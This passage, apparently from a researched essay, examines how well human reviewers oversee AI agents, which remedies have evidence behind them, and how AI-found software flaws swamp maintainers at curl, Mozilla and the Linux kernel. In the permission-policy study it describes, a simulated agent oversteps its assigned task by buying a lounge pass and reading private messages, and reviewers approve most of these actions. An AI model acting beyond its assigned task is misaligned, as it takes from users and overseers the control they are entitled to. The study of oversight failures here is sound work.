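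The curve also overstates the accuracy of fresh reviewers, who never make a mistake in it, and understates that of tired ones, who never recover. In the model, if a new person took over after every 25 cases, five reviewers would catch every dangerous action even with full escalation. The model therefore supports shorter shifts as much as fewer escalations. Anthropic's testers got worse as requests accumulated, which fits the curve's general shape, but they started at about 17 per cent instead of 100.

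### Green's objection

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), argues that weak review can be worse than no review. Many policies allow a government to use a risky algorithm if a person oversees it, but people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies expect. The requirement then makes a faulty system look acceptable without correcting it, and it shifts the blame from the agency and the vendor to the employee who approved the output.

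At the hospital, a board might accept the assistant because a clinician signs every batch. If that clinician notices one serious fault in seven, about the same rate as Anthropic's testers, the signature gives patients little protection. It still reassures the board, and the clinician who signed may be blamed after an accident.

Green proposes that an institution first justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then decide whether to allow the algorithm.

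*VITAL* (2026), a framework for agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that an organisation must test directly, including its timing, effectiveness and the ways it fails. This fits Green's evidence and leads to a similar practical conclusion, that a hospital could not count a reviewer as a safeguard until it had measured what the reviewer catches.

Another reply is that review fails because organisations set it up badly. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a person in the loop is not a real control unless they have the right evidence, an independent basis for judgement, and the power to stop an action before it takes effect. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi likewise want developers to design for the reviewer's attention and memory. These conditions are reasonable, but meeting them doesn't guarantee success. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* had the full requirements,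 the code, a place to test it and the power to change it, but still failed to fix 61 per cent of the silent defects.

One can also defend human authority without claiming that people are good at spotting errors. A committee that decides how much harm to accept doesn't need to stay alert through hundreds of cases. Green's objection is therefore weaker against people who set norms and thresholds than against people who approve a stream of outputs. It is strongest against the Flywheel's medium-risk mode, in which one person reads an agent's summary and authorises the release. The hospital can answer it there only by measuring how well its own reviewers perform and being willing to withdraw the assistant if the results are poor.

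### Testing the remedies

The proposed remedies differ a good deal in how much evidence supports them.

| Remedy | Evidence from people |
|---|---|
| Fewer requests | One trial, in which people received fewer requests but blocked less |
| Planted known faults | Experiments use them to measure reviewers, but have not tested whether they improve review |
| Judging before seeing the recommendation | Trials show less over-reliance on AI advice |
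| Evidence that could prove the agent wrong | A strong association in one study, with no trial of the remedy itself |
| Practice on raw cases | Indirect signs that skill matters, with no trial |

**Fewer requests.** In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the assigned task. One group of participants allowed or denied every action. A second decided only the ten actions that a model passed on to them, which included all seven that went beyond the task. A third first wrote standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action.

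| | Requests per person | Unwanted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Decide on every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Model filters the requests | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Standing rules | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The standing rules cut requests but blocked the fewest unwanted actions. Participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which sent most decisions back to them, and they approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they saw. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group. Participants in all three groups felt well in control.

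After correction for multiple comparisons, the group that wrote standing rules differed significantly from the group that decided on every action, but not from the filtered group. Yan also recruited some of the rule-writers later, outside the original random assignment. The sessions took about 11 minutes, too short for much fatigue, so fewer requests might still help over a full working day. But the trial showed no evidence that people examine each request more closely just because there are fewer of them.

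An operator can plant cases with known errors in a reviewer's queue and record how many the reviewer catches. Anthropic got its figures this way, as did Dissanayake and colleagues, and it is the most direct way for a hospital to meet Green's demand for evidence. A precise estimate takes a fair number of cases. A reviewer who catches 16 of 20 planted faults could have a true catch rate from about 56 to 94 per cent, and catching 80 of 100 narrows the range to about 71 to 87 per cent. Planting 100 faults at four a day takes 25 working days. The software must also prevent any planted reply from reaching a patient.

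Planted faults might also keep reviewers alert by giving them more faults to find. After their first three tasks, participants in *Looks Fine to Me* saw which solutions had failed, and the share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28 to 51 per cent. One said the result had suggested "a trap in the questions". Practice could explain the improvement equally well, since every participant received the feedback. Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted faults without getting better at finding real ones, so the hospital should base the planted faults on recent failures and keep changing them.

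**Judging first** means that the reviewer records a decision before seeing the agent's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduces over-reliance in experiments on AI-assisted decisions, which makes it the best supported of the five remedies. However, some over-reliance remains. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the US Military Academy with the general public, and everyone made an identification before seeing the AI's suggestion. Some still switched to a wrong suggestion, at rates of 9.0 per cent in one sample and 3.9 per cent in the other.

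At the hospital, a clinician could read the patient's message and the draft reply, then choose "send" or "hold" before seeing the oracle's score. This takes longer, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* notes early evidence that people dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI. It also works better for single cases than for batches, because a clinician can't easily assess 20 patches without the agent's account of them. For a batch, the clinician could first judge a few of the raw failures and say what a repair should change.

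**Evidence that could prove the agent wrong.** In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants fixed the defect in 26 of the 35 cases where they produced evidence capable of revealing it, and in 2 of the other 36. Better programmers may have been better at both producing the evidence and fixing the defect. No participant received a tool that supplied such evidence, so the study didn't test whether one would help.

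An agent's explanation is a poor substitute for evidence the reviewer can check. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. For the "stop taking" patch, a paragraph explaining why the phrase is dangerous would probably persuade most clinicians. A list of last month's approved replies containing the phrase would show them within seconds that it also appears in safe advice, such as "do not stop taking". The approval screen could have the clinician enter a result that would make them reject the patch, then search for it before enabling the "approve" button.

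**Practice without AI.** Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI. The evidence for this is indirect. Skilled programmers fixed more silent defects, and *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that people who automatically accepted an agent's changes understood the code less well than people who reviewed each file. Accepting changes automatically may weaken understanding, or people who understand less may be more likely to do it.

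Clinicians could write some replies from the patient's message and chart alone, then compare them with the assistant's drafts. This would maintain their skill and might reveal failures that no agent had found, but it would leave them less time for the queue. If each member of the earlier team of six spent a tenth of the week on it, the average wait at 50 cases an hour would rise from 3.5 to about 12 minutes unless the hospital hired more staff.

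## What automated discovery has done to software security teams

The largest real-world trial of this division of labour is in software security. In 2026, agents found tens of thousands of suspected flaws in widely used programs and drafted fixes for some of them. Maintainers, the programmers who look after each program, still decide which flaws matter and which fixes to release. Some of the organisations involved publish counts that show where the backlogs are.

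### From 37,966 candidates to 629 fixes

Since November 2025, Anthropic has used its Claude models to search open-source software, much of it maintained by volunteers, for security flaws. For some findings, staff at six outside security firms reproduce the suspected flaw, judge its severity and write a report for the maintainers. Anthropic sends other findings straight to maintainers, sometimes because the maintainers have asked for them. The table gives the counts that Anthropic (2026) published on its dashboard on 2 November.

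| Stage | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from the agents | 37,966 | |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | 17% of candidates |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | 94% of those reviewed |
| Reported after review | 1,862 | 31% of those confirmed |
| Reported without review | 3,225 | |
| All reports to maintainers | 5,087 | 13% of candidates |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 71% of reports |
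| Fixed by maintainers | 629 | 12% of reports |

The numbers fall most steeply at the steps that people have to do. At their average rate for the year, the firms would need about five more years to review the remaining 31,590 candidates, and the agents are still adding more. Anthropic describes human review as the rate-limiting step.

The 94 per cent figure is less impressive than it looks because it includes duplicates and real flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. It also may not hold for unreviewed candidates, since the programme gives priority to findings that seem severe. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the total number of reports was lower in November than in October because the company had discovered that many reports duplicated its other findings. Some maintainers had therefore received reports of the same flaw twice, even though Anthropic controlled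 both the search and the reporting.

The agents also overrate severity. By May, people had re-examined 1,752 findings that Claude rated high or critical. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that 91 per cent were real but only 62 per cent deserved the rating. Maintainers seem to be stricter still. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) reports that among findings rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude put 91.5 per cent in the top two grades and the maintainers put 51.3 per cent there. Garrity works for a company that sells vulnerability data, and the comparison covers only the small part of the programme that is public. Still, when nine out of ten findings are rated near the top, the ratings give reviewers little help in deciding what to read first.

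In May, severe flaws took two weeks to fix on average. That average presumably covers only the 75 that had been fixed, out of 530 severe flaws reported by then. Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of fixes: most reports were still within the usual 90 days before publication, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were overloaded. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down.

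The first of those reasons should have mattered less by November, at least for the older reports, yet maintainers had fixed only 12 per cent of everything reported. New reports keep arriving, so the final share will probably be higher, but the backlog is growing. In the ten weeks or so after the late-August counts that Garrity recorded, fixes rose by 208 and candidates by 11,813, or about 57 new candidates for every fix. Waiting also wastes work, since maintainers had already fixed 18 of the published flaws before Anthropic reported them.

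### Firefox

Mozilla searches its own browser, Firefox, for security flaws and employs people to fix them. Its early experiments, in which models only read the code, raised too many false alarms to be useful. Its current agents have to build and run a test to trigger each suspected flaw, and they drop any they can't reproduce. Each agent runs on a temporary machine and searches one file. Mozilla then removes duplicates, ranks the flaws, assigns them to engineers and tracks each fix until it ships.

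Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports 423 security fixes in April, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Claude Mythos Preview found 271 of the flaws, and Mozilla fixed them all in a single version of the browser. Mozilla rated 180 of these high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Outsiders reported another 41, and Mozilla found the remaining 111 by various methods, including other AI models.

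These figures show that an organisation can repair hundreds of flaws in a month if it commits enough people. At Mozilla, more than 100 people contributed code, and others tested fixes, ranked flaws and managed releases. Mozilla says the work took long days over several months. The figures don't give a success rate, because Mozilla counts the flaws it fixed but doesn't say how many candidates its engineers rejected.

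Companies that repair their own code have a large advantage over volunteers who receive reports from strangers. Anthropic makes the same comparison. Its business customers used one of its tools to fix more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, mostly without the negotiations that open-source repairs require.

Mozilla also benefited from a change its engineers had made to the browser's design before it began using agents. After several clever reports of one kind of attack, they had ruled out the whole class instead of fixing each case. The agents' records showed many attempts of that kind, which the new design stopped.

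### Agents that write the fixes

Google DeepMind's CodeMender agent finds and repairs flaws. In one example, it rewrites a function and a model judge checks whether it still does the same job. If the judge finds a difference, the agent tries again. Google DeepMind (2025) said in October that its researchers reviewed every patch before sending it to a project. The Hacker News (2025) quotes two of the researchers as saying the agent had contributed 72 security fixes in six months, some to programs as large as 4.5 million lines of code.

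Seventy-two fixes is about 12 a month. The total includes only successes, so working out how often the agent's patches are good enough would also require the number of drafts that the researchers or maintainers rejected.

GitHub, which hosts software projects, uses an agent called CI Doctor for a more routine job: investigating failures in the automated checks that run whenever a programmer changes the code. The agent reads the logs, looks for similar past failures and suggests a repair. GitHub's *Meet the Workflows* reports that maintainers merged 9 of its 13 proposed fixes, or 69 per cent. The fixes included a retry after a failed download and a check before downloading.

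With only 13 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 39 to 91 per cent. Merging shows only that a person accepted the fix, not that it works. But this is a good kind of task to delegate, because the failure is already visible, a rerun shows whether it has gone, and rejecting four bad proposals in 13 takes a person little time.

### What happened to curl

curl is a program for transferring data, with perhaps 30 billion installations worldwide and a small team of maintainers. In May 2026 the team was receiving more than one security report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024, as its lead developer wrote in Stenberg's *The pressure*. Stenberg was spending almost every working day on them.

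Before 2025, curl's security team confirmed more than 15 per cent of reports as vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share fell below 5 per cent, as people sent in AI-written reports of flaws that did not exist. curl stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026 to remove the incentive. By April the share was back at 15 to 16 per cent, although nearly every report now involved AI (Stenberg, 2026, *High-Quality Chaos*).

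The recovery didn't reduce the work. In a period of 2025 when curl received 100 reports, fewer than 5 were vulnerabilities, and the team had to examine and reject about 95. Over the same length of time in spring 2026, it received about 200, of which about 31 were vulnerabilities and 169 were not. The team had six times as many vulnerabilities to fix and nearly twice as many other reports to assess. Better reports also take longer to assess. In the October slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) put the time at hours to days for each report and added that the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the flaw.

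It is hard to tell how much the end of the rewards contributed, because the models improved at about the same time. curl had also been unusual in that its reports rose sharply during the worst period, while those to comparable projects that paid rewards, such as Ruby and Rails, stayed mostly flat. But when Stenberg asked on social media whether others were now seeing more and better reports, people from more than two dozen projects said yes. Infosecurity's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* describes the same shift in the main problem, from poor quality to high volume. The inbox of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, went from about nine messages a month to roughly 70.

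Bad reports are still a problem in some places. Google stopped accepting submissions to its open-source reward programme on 1 October after a rise in invalid ones, according to TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem*. A Linux Foundation survey that month found that low-quality AI material affects large projects most and that their maintainers now rank burnout as their main concern (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*).

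### New rules for reports

Maintainers can't control how many people search their code, so they have changed what they accept.

| Organisation | Change in 2026 | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| curl | No rewards since the end of January | Fewer invented flaws |
| curl | No security reports accepted in July | Rest for the team |
| curl | Low- and medium-severity reports handled in public since 26 October | More people to share the work |
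| Linux kernel | Reporters must treat flaws found with AI as public | Fewer duplicates |
| GitHub | Reports must include a working demonstration | Less time spent on theoretical flaws |
| Google | Reward programme closed to new reports since 1 October | Time to reconsider it |

Security reports about the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, usually go to a private list so that attackers don't learn about a flaw before the fix is ready. But many people were running the same AI tools on the same code and finding the same flaws, often on the same day. No single team could solve this problem, because none could see what the others had sent. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) quotes Linus Torvalds, who created the kernel, calling the list "almost entirely unmanageable". Tom's Hardware adds that maintainers were spending their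 time pointing people to fixes they had merged weeks earlier.

In May, Torvalds proposed that any security flaw found by AI should count as public, in an exchange with Tarreau, who was already redrafting the rules (*Documentation*, 2026). The reasoning is that if one person's tool can find a flaw, so can an attacker's. *Security bugs*, in the Linux kernel documentation, now includes this rule but asks people not to publish the code that triggers the flaw. It also asks for a short plain-text report, a tested way to reproduce the flaw and, if possible, a tested fix.

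These demands move work back to the people who run the agents. If an agent has to produce a working test before it files a report, the maintainer doesn't have to spend an afternoon finding out that the flaw doesn't exist. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft did this checking for maintainers, reducing thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

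curl's latest change is a compromise. Anyone can now follow and help with the assessment of less serious reports, as Stenberg explains in *Scrutinize our assessments*. Each report takes as much work as before, but more people can share it. Attackers also get a little longer to use a flaw before the fix ships, which is why the team still handles serious ones in private. More than 90 per cent of recent submissions fell below that level.

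Money might help more than rules, depending on what it buys. TNW (2026) reports that Anthropic put $35 million of credits into a fund for open-source security in August. Credits for running models can pay for drafting and testing fixes, but they don't directly provide the additional developers that Stenberg wants companies to pay for.

### Forty-one faults or five vulnerabilities

In November, Anthropic's scanning service sent the curl team 45 suspected vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg gives the team's verdicts in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, and they show how much an agent's accuracy depends on how accuracy is defined.

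| curl's verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The agents had found a real fault in 41 of the 45 cases (91 per cent), close to the 94 per cent on Anthropic's dashboard. But only 11 per cent were vulnerabilities by curl's standard. Stenberg describes the reported problems as more theoretical than the ones users run into. Similarly, the team had accepted only one of the five "confirmed" vulnerabilities from an earlier scan by Mythos.

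curl was also raising its standard at the time. Stenberg says openly that the team now classes more of the unlikely cases as ordinary bugs, so the 11 per cent isn't directly comparable with the 15 per cent from April. The change is defensible, because every official vulnerability sets off work for security teams around the world. It is also what one would expect from overloaded people, and someone comparing the two figures without knowing about the change might conclude that the agents had got worse.

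Many of the findings came with a suggested patch. A few patches were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through a long report and write the fix. The finding that was completely wrong recommended a change that would have created the weakness it warned about. Eleven of the 41 faults were still open when Stenberg wrote.

Stenberg is considering leaving the programme because the findings were so minor. That could be a mistake, since a source of mostly trivial findings may still be worth reading for the occasional serious one. In September an Anthropic researcher using the same scanner had reported one of curl's worst flaws in years. The team confirmed it within hours and moved its next release forward by two weeks.

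### From software flaws to AI behaviour

A hospital overseeing its assistant will probably face the same shortage of human judgement. Agents can fill the verification queue much faster than clinicians can empty it, and the agents' severity ratings are also likely to need correction. But the hospital's position is closer to Mozilla's than to curl's because it runs the search itself. It can pause the red team when the queue holds more than a week's work and use the computing time to check and group the findings it already has.

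Releasing a patch should be easier for a hospital that runs its own oracle than for an open-source maintainer. After a maintainer fixes a flaw, millions of users may not install the new version for months, but the hospital can update every copy the same day. Without a trial group, a bad patch would spread just as fast.

Proving a flaw is harder. Under the kernel's rule, a flaw that nobody can reproduce isn't a security flaw. The hospital can apply this rule to the oracle, since the same version should score a stored reply the same way each time, but not to the assistant. If the assistant gives a dangerous answer to a certain message once in 200 attempts, a checker who sends the message ten more times has about a 5 per cent chance of seeing that answer again, even though the danger is real.

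Testing a fix also depends on having a clear requirement. Krentsel and colleagues separate the requirement gap from the *evaluation gap*, where a program passes its tests but breaks a stated requirement. Developers can close the evaluation gap, sometimes with a formal proof, when the requirements and the assumed conditions of use are fixed. Security teams work mostly on this gap, because almost everyone agrees that a program shouldn't crash or leak its memory. Many of the hospital's norms are harder to test, so rates like 94 per cent confirmed or 69 per cent merged are a poor guide to what the hospital should expect.

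Developers also face a *model gap* between the conditions they assume and those the system runs in. A program can pass every test and then fail because an update to other software leaves it with less memory. A patch to the hospital's oracle can fail in the same way if the tests use tidy messages but patients write in fragments.

Even in security, people disagree about what counts as a vulnerability. In December 2025 the curl team fixed a bug in how curl checked website names, but decided the bug was too unlikely to cause harm to count as one. The person who reported it appealed to MITRE, which oversees the numbering of known vulnerabilities. Stenberg heard of the appeal on 10 February and received the verdict, in curl's favour, on 24 June. The argument over the label took more than four months, although nobody disputed the facts or the fix. A hospital will have more such arguments, often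 while the disputed reply is still going out to patients, so its rules should name the person who decides in the meantime.
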